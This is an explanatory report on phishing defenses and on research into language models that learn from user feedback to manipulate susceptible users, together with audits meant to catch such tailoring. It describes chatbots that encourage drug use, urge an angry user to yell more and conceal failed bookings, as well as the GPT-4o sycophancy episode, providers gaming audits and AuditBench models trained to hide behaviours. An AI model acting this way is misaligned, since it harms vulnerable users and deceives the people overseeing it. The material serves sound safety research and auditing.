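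The stories in the emails varied much more widely than the actions they requested. The most common of the 15 themes, promotions, accounted for 21.3% of the emails, followed by invoices, account problems and romance. In 73.0% of the emails, the only request was to open a link, and in another 13.6% it was to call or message someone. These are reported emails, so the most convincing phishing may be missing.

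A repeated request helps a filter only if legitimate emails don't make the same one, and most newsletters also ask readers to open a link. A combination of features is more useful. Of the 143,089 PDF files attached to the emails, 64.6% presented an invoice in a company's name and asked the reader to get in touch, usually by phone. A filter could check for that combination even in a new invoice.

Individual phone numbers repeat much less. Park and colleagues found 44,344 different numbers in the PDFs, and the ten most common appeared in only 10.7% of the files that contained a phone number. Cryptocurrency wallets repeat somewhat more. The 10,352 emails that asked only for a cryptocurrency payment contained 2,539 wallet addresses, about one for every four emails.

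Phishing links may share infrastructure even if no two are the same. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports statistics from Cofense, which sells phishing defenses. In 2025, 76% of the links that began an infection appeared only once among Cofense's customers, but 94% of those used infrastructure that the company had seen before. If both figures are right, only about 5% of links appeared once and used infrastructure new to Cofense. The article doesn't define reused infrastructure, though. If the term includes large hosting services, blocking that infrastructure would also block many legitimate websites.

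Cofense also classed 18% of malicious emails as conversational attacks, which ask for a reply or a routine business task and need no link or attachment. A filter then has little to examine beyond the sender and the text.

The company whose model wrote the emails may also find repetition, because the requests for them can be nearly the same, like the search-engine spam requests that Clio grouped.

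### Checking who the sender claims to be

Liu and colleagues designed PiMRef to check the sender's claimed identity instead of looking for familiar text. A small language model extracts the organization named as the sender and any request for action. The software then looks up the organization's official email domains and raises an alarm if the sender's domain isn't among them and the email contains such a request. For example, an invitation in the name of a well-known computing conference is suspicious if it comes from a domain the conference doesn't use, however well it fits the reader's research.

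When an email claims to come from a colleague but doesn't name an organization, PiMRef compares the sender's domain with the recipient's. Without this step, it caught 65% of ordinary phishing in one test instead of 91%. PiMRef also requires that an email ask for something before flagging it, and dropping this requirement raised the false positive rate from 1.2% to 13.8%.

PiMRef caught 86.4% of the 14,672 tailored emails, and 81% of the 500 that the researchers rearranged. It takes about 0.05 seconds per email, although looking up an unfamiliar organization takes about seven minutes. It wrongly flagged 0.28% of a separate collection of 90,155 harmless emails, often because an organization had used an outside mailing service. Ten senders caused most of these errors, so exempting them would remove most of the errors. In the field test with three volunteers, PiMRef caught all 87 simulated emails,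 and about 90% of its alerts were correct.

The method works only if the email claims a checkable identity. Park and colleagues found that 32.3% of phishing emails, including most romance scams, impersonated no organization. PiMRef also scored close to chance in eight of Chen and colleagues' tests. Their benchmark concentrates on message text, so a likely explanation is that many samples lacked the sender's address, which PiMRef needs for its comparison.

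A fraudster could also forge an official address or break into a real account. Email providers can detect most forgery by checking whether the domain owner has authorized the sending server. Liu and colleagues found forged addresses in only about 10% of phishing emails in one public collection, so this check misses most phishing. An email from a colleague's hacked account passes both the server check and PiMRef.

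### Protecting logins and payments

Some defenses work even if nobody recognizes the message as phishing. A passkey is a login method that uses a secret key stored on the user's device, and the browser will use that key only on the website it was created for. If a tailored email leads someone to a fake bank page, the passkey won't work there, and the user has no password to type in by mistake. This protects the login, but it can't stop an email from tricking the user into installing malicious software or sending money.

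Payments need a separate check. If a supplier emails new bank details, the company can call the supplier on a number it already has, not the one in the email, or require a second employee to approve the change. The language models in Heiding and colleagues' study similarly recommended verifying suspicious requests through another channel. This check works equally well against a mass mailing and an email written for one accountant.

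Schroeder and colleagues recommend passkeys and other proofs of identity for social platforms too, to make it more expensive to run thousands of fake personas. They acknowledge that millions of internet users lack identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents may need anonymity. They therefore suggest letting verified people post anonymously.

These checks are weakest when the victim trusts the fraudster and acts alone. Someone who sends money to a supposed partner may log in to the real bank, enter the correct account number and confirm the payment when the bank asks. Romance accounted for 11.9% of the emails that Park and colleagues studied.

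## Models that learn to single out susceptible users

Harmful tailoring can also develop in training, without a fraudster directing it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which a chatbot trained on users' ratings learned to give harmful advice to the few users who would approve of it.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

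The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already behaved safely in most of their tests. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single answers labeled good or bad. This suits the feedback that companies get for free, since users usually rate one answer instead of comparing two. Training repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to thousands of simulated users, each with a new situation.
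2. A language model playing the user rates the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second group less likely.

The researchers did this in four settings:

- **Therapy:** users describe a problem such as drinking or theft, and want permission to continue.
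- **Booking:** users want a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always fails, which they can't see.
- **Advice:** users are unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication. Those who do it always enjoy it at first, and rate the rest of the conversation accordingly.
- **Politics:** users ask questions that reveal their own views.

When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behavior became common within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use, reported failed bookings as successful, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one over three times the size of the Llama model, learned similar behavior.

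Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so the researchers mixed susceptible users with users who were not susceptible. Each user had a memory field that listed age, job, history, habits of thought and character traits. The traits implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to harm them while behaving normally with the rest.

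In one pair of conversations, Mateo, a 35-year-old restaurant owner, writes that he yelled at his sous chef, snapped at his wife and wants to control his anger. In one version, his memory field describes him as receptive to feedback and willing to explore the causes of his anger. The chatbot praises him for recognizing the harm and suggests looking for what triggers his anger. The other version changes only the traits in the memory field, describing him as open to the chatbot's suggestions and convinced that its advice is infallible. The same chatbot tells him that his staff and family are weak, that he should yell at them more often, and that his wife should be more submissive.

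The researchers made the two cases nearly identical for illustration, but the users in training had entirely different situations. A system like Clio would probably put both conversations in the same cluster about managing anger.

### Why targeting earns the highest reward

Susceptible users gave high ratings only when the chatbot endorsed what they were tempted to do, and the other users preferred honest help. A chatbot that treats everyone alike therefore has to disappoint one group. Williams and colleagues measured the average rating that each group gave to three versions of the chatbot. The last column combines those ratings for a population in which 2% are susceptible:

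| Version | Susceptible users | Other users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only on susceptible users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained on the 2% mixture | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

Harmful behavior raises the average rating slightly when the model limits it to users who approve of it, though it would lower the average sharply if directed at everyone. Most of the rise from 6.74 to 7.13 comes from the other users. If susceptible users had still given 4.30, the combined rating would have reached 7.08, so targeting them added less than 0.05 points. A developer who tracked only average satisfaction would see an improvement and no sign of the harm.

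Training can pick up such a small gain because it learns from individual conversations. Conversations with susceptible users change how the chatbot treats people with the same traits. Other conversations needn't undo this change, since they involve people with different traits. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the absolute number of susceptible users in the data probably matters more than their share. They compare this to learning about Paris, which doesn't require 5% of the training text to be about Paris. If they are right, a service with a billion users could have enough examples even if far fewer than 2% of those users were susceptible.

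A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular cue. Attackers usually plant one by tampering with the training data, but here ordinary optimization produced something very similar without an attacker. The researchers also examined the chatbot's written reasoning in a version trained with 10% susceptible users and found little sign of malice. The chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although it sometimes planned to leave out the drawbacks.

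Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but not ones that fit a single annotator's weaknesses. Feedback from users carries a greater risk of targeting, because the memory an assistant uses to help them also contains information about how they differ from each other.

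### When the cue is less obvious

A memory field that practically labels someone as gullible makes targeting easy. The researchers therefore tried four other cues, with half of the users susceptible:

| Difference between the two kinds of user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Favorite color in the memory field: red for susceptible users, blue for others | Targeting, faster than with the original traits |
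| No memory field, fairly clear differences in the first message | Targeting, faster than with the original traits |
| No memory field, subtle differences in the first message | It struggled at first, but did better once users had replied |
| No difference until the user replies | Harmful behavior, but it often misjudged which kind of user it had |

In the last two cases, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. Imprecise targeting should be easier to detect, because the harm also reaches users who dislike it and may complain.

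The ratings in the earlier table suggest how reliable a cue must be. With a susceptible user, harmful advice earns 8.61 instead of 4.30, a gain of 4.31. With anyone else it earns 1.42 instead of 7.14, a loss of 5.72. It therefore raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above

5.72 / (4.31 + 5.72) = 57%

If half of all users are susceptible, a cue only has to be 1.3 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that a user who shows it is susceptible above 57%. The cue has to be about 65 times as common if 2% of users are susceptible, and about 13,000 times if one in 10,000 is. These figures are rough, since they come from simulated ratings in one setting. They suggest that when susceptible users are a tiny share of all users, targeting them is worthwhile only if the model has a very reliable way to recognize them, even if there are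 many of them. A trait that the user states could be reliable enough, but the tone of a first message probably wouldn't be.

Williams and colleagues tested cases where few users were susceptible and an obvious cue identified them, and cases where many users were susceptible and the cues were subtle. They didn't report a test with few susceptible users and subtle cues, which is probably the most realistic case.

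### Benchmarks that missed the harm

The researchers then checked whether standard tests would have warned a developer. One sycophancy benchmark measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. Another measures how much its comments on a poem, argument or math solution change when the user claims to like it or to have written it. A toxicity benchmark has the model complete the beginnings of sentences. Higher scores are worse on all three:

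| Version of the therapy chatbot | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety data added to training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot trained on the 2% mixture scored about the same as the original model, or marginally better. Targeting only partly explains this, because even the version trained entirely on susceptible users scored no worse on comments about people's work and only moderately worse on the other two tests. So these benchmarks were partly measuring the wrong thing, and would have been weak evidence of safety even without targeting.

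None of the benchmark questions included a susceptible user's traits. The researchers expected much worse scores with those traits added, but had not run that test when they discussed it in the comments on their blog post. Asking the chatbot about its principles would not have revealed the problem either. The version trained with 10% susceptible users answered that recommending substance use is never excusable, yet it reliably recommended it to users with the traits of the susceptible group.

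### Safety data and filtering

Developers often mix examples of safe behavior into training so that a model doesn't lose its earlier safety training. Williams and colleagues tried this with two public datasets, but the safe examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They did improve the benchmark scores (last row of the table), so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was solved.

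The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering reduced harm in several settings, but no version worked well in all of them.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway, apparently by learning from the conversations that passed the filter. If slightly indulgent answers consistently get better ratings than firm ones, training pushes the model toward indulgence, and it can become much more indulgent than any example it was trained on. The judge eventually rejected almost all of the therapy conversations. A developer could hardly overlook that, but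 if only 2% of users were susceptible, the judge might reject only about 2% of conversations.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead. One user had wondered whether subtitles at a film festival would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that they might be and suggested watching a trailer first. Another user had worried that *Swan Lake* might be slow, and the chatbot said its pace might not suit everyone. The judge could see the tool's error message, and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

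The chatbot based each excuse on the user's own doubts, so the excuses had little in common. But in every conversation, a booking had failed and the chatbot didn't mention it. A company could search its logs for unmentioned booking failures without judging whether the advice about ballet was sincere.

### How realistic the experiment is

The simulated users are an obvious weakness. The susceptible ones rewarded bad advice every time, while real people are inconsistent and rarely rate anything. In the simulations, the booking tool never worked and harmful actions always felt good at first. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would need to behave this way, and that training such a chatbot on real users would be expensive and possibly unethical. They acknowledge that their results don't show how common the problem is in practice.

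Llama-3-8B is also tiny by current standards. A more capable model might follow its safety training more reliably, but it might also be better at recognizing susceptible people. The Gemma results show that the behavior isn't limited to one small model, but they don't show which effect would be stronger in a frontier model in 2026.

Commercial training also combines many reward signals. Rewarding accuracy and safety as well as approval discourages the model from indulging anyone. The experiment therefore shows what user feedback can do when little else counteracts it. In commercial training, the strength of that counteracting effect depends on how a company weights its signals, and at least one company got the weighting wrong.

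### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

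In OpenAI's aggregate tests before release, the new version generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success largely by users' approval. If a model learns to win approval in harmful ways, its approval in the trial will rise. This weakness is separate from those that tailoring creates, since it would exist even if everyone received identical flattery.

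By Sunday, April 27, soon after the release, usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the model's previous version the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them could notice the same change at once.

The main difference from the therapy chatbot is that the GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic in general, so almost any tester could have found the behavior by looking for it. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. It didn't report that the model had learned to single out susceptible people. The episode confirms that user ratings can push a commercial model toward harmful agreement, but not that they lead it to target susceptible users.

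### Sycophancy toward everyone and harm to a few

Later studies of user profiles help to separate the two. Wang and colleagues, whose tests of 13 models appeared earlier, call their method PRISK. Part of it measures whether a model keeps a balanced view when it knows the user's preference. An LLM judge compares each answer with a general one, and a score of 100 means that the answer didn't drift toward the user's view:

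| Model | No user context | With profile | With profile and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 46.5 | 44.9 |

To test whether the sycophancy depended on who the user was, the researchers took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and asked each one with 20 different profiles. At least three quarters of the profiles led to sycophancy on 57.8% of the questions, while a quarter or fewer did on only 5.5%. Most of this sycophancy therefore occurs with most profiles, and an auditor could find it by attaching almost any profile to the test questions.

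The 5.5% is probably an underestimate of how many questions produce sycophantic answers for only a few people. The researchers selected questions that had already produced a sycophantic answer. If they did this by asking each question with one profile, a question that causes sycophancy with 10% of profiles was one-ninth as likely to be selected as one that does so with 90%. The 5.5% also covers only biased answers to questions about, for example, a philosopher's importance, which are far from encouraging drug use.

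Sycophancy toward everyone can still escape a test that averages the positions in a model's answers. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. If users are evenly split between two views, the answers they get could look balanced on average even though almost every user is told they are right. An auditor has to measure how much the answers agree with each user's own view instead.

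Asking a model to first consider whether the profile was relevant helped somewhat. When GPT-5.4 mini had a profile and memories, this raised its score from 20.3 to 48.0, still far below the 99.5 it scored without them.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real chats instead of invented memories like PRISK's. They collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students, then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a memory profile based on each student's chats. The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. They had no significant effect on GPT-5.1, so memory doesn't seem to inevitably cause the problem.

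*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with claims that a good answer would have corrected or qualified. The Meta researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and tested 14 models. Putting the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using someone else's profile instead made little difference, so the models were responding to the profile's information about the user.

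Some users fared worse even when the models had no profile of them. The models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the message suggested that the user wasn't open to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed very open to it. This resembles the targeting in the therapy experiment, since the models were least likely to correct the users who seemed least willing to be corrected. But the difference is a matter of degree, and the affected group is large and recognizable. An auditor can measure the difference by writing test messages in both styles.

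### What real users reward

Targeting can develop from user feedback only if some people reward harmful answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this in three datasets of people's choices between AI answers. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. For moral or personal claims that were wrong, the gap grew to 23.4 points. In another dataset, which sampled people from five countries to study differences in values, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, meaning that participants slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

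The preference for agreement was also stronger in conversations with users who seemed closed to disagreement. This is a mild, real version of the incentive in the therapy experiment, where only some users reward validation. The study didn't train a model on these judgments, so it doesn't show that a model would learn to exploit the difference.

Replacing users with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. The same researchers had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. They then trained a small Llama model on 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values.

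Ratings from an assistant's own users are consistent with this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Clio to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or decisions. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

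In about 50 cases, users seemed to have adopted and acted on a conspiracy theory or other false belief that Claude had validated. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Potential harm was more common among vulnerable users, but this doesn't show that Claude treated them differently, because people in a crisis may ask riskier questions.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Google DeepMind trial, found less reason for concern about personalization. In the trial, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations or used their survey answers, while for others it had no personal information. Several changes over the five days, including how close people felt to the chatbot, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization. Personalization did affect how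 people sought advice and shared information.

The trial compared averages between groups of about 330 people. If 2% of each group were susceptible, an effect on those seven or so people would hardly show in the average.

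## Audits that never meet the affected user

A company can test its assistant on thousands of questions without including a single susceptible user. Auditors usually send each question to the model with no profile, memory or earlier conversation attached, which researchers call an offline evaluation. This measures how the model treats a default user, who has no history with the assistant and writes like the author of the test. Hardly anyone who uses an assistant with memory remains a default user for long. The benchmarks that missed the therapy chatbot's harm were offline evaluations.

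### Offline tests compared with real users

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their own accounts and send back the answers. They also sent the questions directly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user's history.

Real users got much more varied answers than the offline tests did. One question asked for five companies the user might like. Tesla appeared in 93% of offline answers but only 35% of answers to real users. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. The other eight questions that asked for recommendations showed the same pattern. On one multiple-choice medical question, real users received all four possible answers, including some that never appeared offline.

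Personalization is meant to vary recommendations, so the Tesla result isn't a sign of harm. The medical question is more worrying because only one answer is right, although the researchers chose questions on which the bare models already gave inconsistent answers. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from users' histories, because chat apps add their own instructions to each request, and these could change the answers too. About half the people who started the survey dropped out, and four of the 32 conversations the researchers could check contained earlier messages that shouldn't have been there.

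Wang, Ho and Koyejo tested whether invented users could stand in for real ones by attaching random past conversations, past conversations on related topics, or a short profile. The profiles produced the most varied recommendations, often more varied than those real users got. An auditor can therefore easily produce varied recommendations without matching how they vary among real users.

A short invented history may also contain too little information for the model to tailor its answers. In the study by Jain and colleagues, students' real chat histories averaged about 34,000 tokens. Political explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could correctly infer those views from the history. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the user, with Llama 4 Scout increasing by 15%. An auditor therefore needs a comparison with irrelevant history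 to separate tailoring from the effect of a long input.

Invented users may also react unrealistically. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked four LLM judges to predict which parts of a personalized research report its real reader would dislike. None did better than always guessing the more common answer.

Whoever or whatever grades the answers may also assume a default user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge rate answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general health and finance questions. Without information about the user, the judge rated the answers about 5 out of 7, or safe. When given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with low income, heavy debt and a chronic illness, it rated the same answers about 3, or somewhat unsafe. Including up to five facts about the user in the question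 did not close the gap. The researchers didn't check these ratings against a large set of human ones, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But ratings for users with low vulnerability stayed the same or rose slightly, so adding a profile did not by itself lower the ratings.

### Changing who asks the question

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, propose a more systematic approach called Situated Interaction Auditing. Most older bias tests ask a model to judge someone else, for instance by ranking job applicants. The new framework tests how the model treats the person it is talking to. The auditor keeps the request the same and changes only the signals about who is making it. These signals fall into three types:

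- names and other surface markers, from which a model may infer gender, ethnicity or class
- writing style and dialect
- stated identity, such as a user mentioning their religion or a diagnosis

Auditors should use signals that real users give and test them separately and together. Abeliuk and colleagues also recommend measuring several outcomes, because two answers can have the same tone while one leaves out a useful option. They group the outcomes into language quality, tone, coverage of the necessary information, factual consistency and numerical recommendations. Auditors should choose the measures in advance. Otherwise, they could try dozens and report only those that happened to show a difference.

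In the nurse's case, such an audit would quickly find the lower salary figure if somebody had thought to include recent arrival among the signals.

Abeliuk and colleagues tried the method with Chilean names. Each request began with the user's name and then asked for practical advice in Spanish in one of nine domains, including employment. One set of 20 names varied only gender. A second set of 118 combinations of first name and surname varied both gender and social status. The researchers gave the requests to GPT-4o mini and two Qwen models, and measured sentence complexity, tone and content.

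Across all domains combined, the differences were small and mostly not statistically significant. The main exception was employment advice, where GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, the user with the high-status name would get the more positive answer in about 63% of randomly chosen pairs. Users with low-status names got more hedging, but also more emphatic language. An LLM judge rated the answers to high-status names as more helpful, by 0.26 standard deviations.

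Qwen-2.5 was instead more positive toward low-status names, and Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. An auditor who averaged the three models could have found almost no difference, even though two of them treated users differently based on their names.

The evidence for any one of these effects is fairly weak. The researchers tested many combinations of domain, model and measure without correcting for all of them together, so they call the employment pattern descriptive. The judge's helpfulness ratings also agreed only moderately with human ones (a rank correlation of 0.42). The study still shows that this kind of audit is cheap to run.

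### Different signals for the same group

An auditor testing how an assistant treats Black users has to signal the user's race, and the result depends heavily on which signal the auditor uses. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four: a first name, African American dialect, past conversations from real people, and a direct statement in the assistant's memory. They sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and the right answer never depended on race or gender.

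The type of signal affected the answers more than the race it indicated did. Signals of the same type changed the answers almost identically for Black and white users, with a correlation of about 0.98. When two different types of signal indicated the same race, the correlation between their effects was only about 0.66.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals led to opposite conclusions about which race got the better outcome, by more than chance could easily explain. The results for gender were the same. An audit that used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about which group got the better outcome in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

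One reason is that models often don't connect these signals with race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from a direct statement, about 10% of the time from dialect and less than 2% from past conversations. Another model, OLMo2-7B, never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. So asking a model to guess a user's traits is a poor test of whether it treats that user differently.

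Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found similar inconsistency with seven models, six types of signal and a wider range of tasks. They looked for significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity in 24 combinations of task and trait:

| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with significant differences |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
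| Past conversations written by real people | 9 of 24 |
| Direct statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

Real conversations are the most realistic of the three signals. Compared with them, an audit based on names would have found too few differences, and one based on direct statements too many. Direct statements also changed which differences appeared. Another signal produced exactly the same significant differences in only two of the nine combinations where real conversations mattered.

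Abeliuk and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a name and a direct statement give the model different information. On that view, there is no single "effect of race" that the signals measure well or badly. This matters less to an auditor looking for harm than to one who wants to certify that an assistant is fair. If an assistant gives worse advice to people who write in a certain dialect, those people are worse off, whatever happens to users who state their race. But a test with names that finds no difference is very weak evidence that dialect or stored memories make no difference.

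### Testing combinations of signals

Real users give many signals at once, and some harm may depend on a combination. With 50 possible signals, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. An auditor can test many combinations at once by inventing users with random sets of signals. If each of 2,000 invented users has a 20% chance of getting each signal, independently of the others, about 80 of them will have any particular pair.

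That is enough to find a large effect. If a pair of signals raised the rate of harmful answers to one question from 5% to 35%, the auditor would need about 75 users with the pair to detect the increase after correcting for 1,225 tests. Effects that depend on three signals are harder to detect, since only about 16 of the 2,000 users would have any particular three.

So the number of combinations may not be the main obstacle, but the auditor still has to think of the signals. A test with 2,000 invented users would expose the assistant that tells certain people to stop a prescribed medicine, but only if the 50 signals included complaints about side effects and complaints about the doctor, and the test included a question about medicine.

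### When the provider recognizes the audit

The audits described so far assume that the company gives the auditor the same answers it would give anyone else, but it might not. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had learned which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were using to look for scam ads in its public ad library. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found in Japan, so the library looked cleaner to the regulators without Meta having to verify every advertiser.

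Godinot and colleagues study a simpler case, in which a system gives yes-or-no answers and a regulator compares the share of yes answers in two groups. A provider that knows the questions can hide a small violation by changing very few answers. If the regulator asks about 200 people from each group and the difference is one percentage point above the legal limit, changing two of the 400 answers is enough.

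The proposed solution is to hide from the provider which answers the auditor checks. The provider and the auditor first agree on a long list of possible questions. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then picks a random sample and retrieves only those answers, using private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, which the provider's computer combines with the entire table of answers. Only the auditor can decrypt the result, so the provider never learns which answers the auditor retrieved.

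A dishonest provider now has to change answers throughout the list. Let N be the number of people from the smaller group on the list, n the number from that group in the auditor's sample, and δ the risk of failing that the provider will accept. According to the paper's main theorem, the provider can keep its risk within δ by changing this many answers:

(true gap − allowed gap + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

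The provider has to bring the gap across the whole list below the limit by a safety margin, because it can't know whether the gap in the sample will be larger.

Suppose a lender approves 62% of one group and 50% of another, and the regulator allows a gap of 10 points. The list contains 10,000 people from each group, and the auditor samples 2,000 from each. The auditor also knows the lender's real decisions for 50 people in the sample, and the lender can't tell which people they are. For a 5% risk of failing, the formula gives:

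| | Lender knows the sample | Sample is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 40 of 4,000 | 862 of 20,000 |
| Share changed | 1% | 4.3% |
| Chance that the 50 known decisions reveal a change | 39% | 89% |

The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider, but fewer could work. By a normal approximation, the lender in this example would need only about 430 changes for a 95% chance of passing, and the auditor would catch it 66% of the time. With 200 changes, the lender would be no easier to catch than when it knew the sample, but it would fail the audit about half the time. Hiding the sample therefore helps, but less than the formula implies.

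Godinot and colleagues also calculated detection rates for three real datasets, assuming that the provider tried to hide half of its gap and the auditor knew 50 answers in advance. Hiding the sample raised the chance of detecting a concealed racial gap from 68% to 90% for software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8% for hate speech detection, where the smaller language group made up only 8% of the list. A provider can hide a gap with few changes when one group is small, so the audit is seriously limited if susceptible users are rare.

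Hiding the questions also doesn't make the auditor resemble a susceptible user. If the list contains 20,000 medical questions with no user context, a model that misleads only people with certain traits can answer all of them well. The audit would miss the harm even if the provider were completely honest. The auditor could add whole user profiles and memories to the list, and the method would hide which of these mattered, but someone would first have to know which profiles to include. Godinot and colleagues similarly warn that passing the audit may mean little outside the list if the list isn't representative.

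The auditor also can't ask follow-up questions that depend on the last answer, because the provider has to prepare its answers before the audit. This matters because in the therapy experiments, some versions of the chatbot identified susceptible users better once those users had replied. The model also receives every question on the list, so if it behaves better whenever a question looks like a test, keeping the auditor's choice secret from the company doesn't prevent that.

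### Searching a model for a hidden behavior

If nobody knows which users to imitate, auditors can examine the model for signs of a behavior without first guessing its trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works on 56 models. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that the researchers trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors.

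An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always write system prompts and chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them was right.

Three of the tools change how the auditor prompts the model. Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The agent could write the inputs for these tools itself, or a helper model could generate many different ones:

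| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

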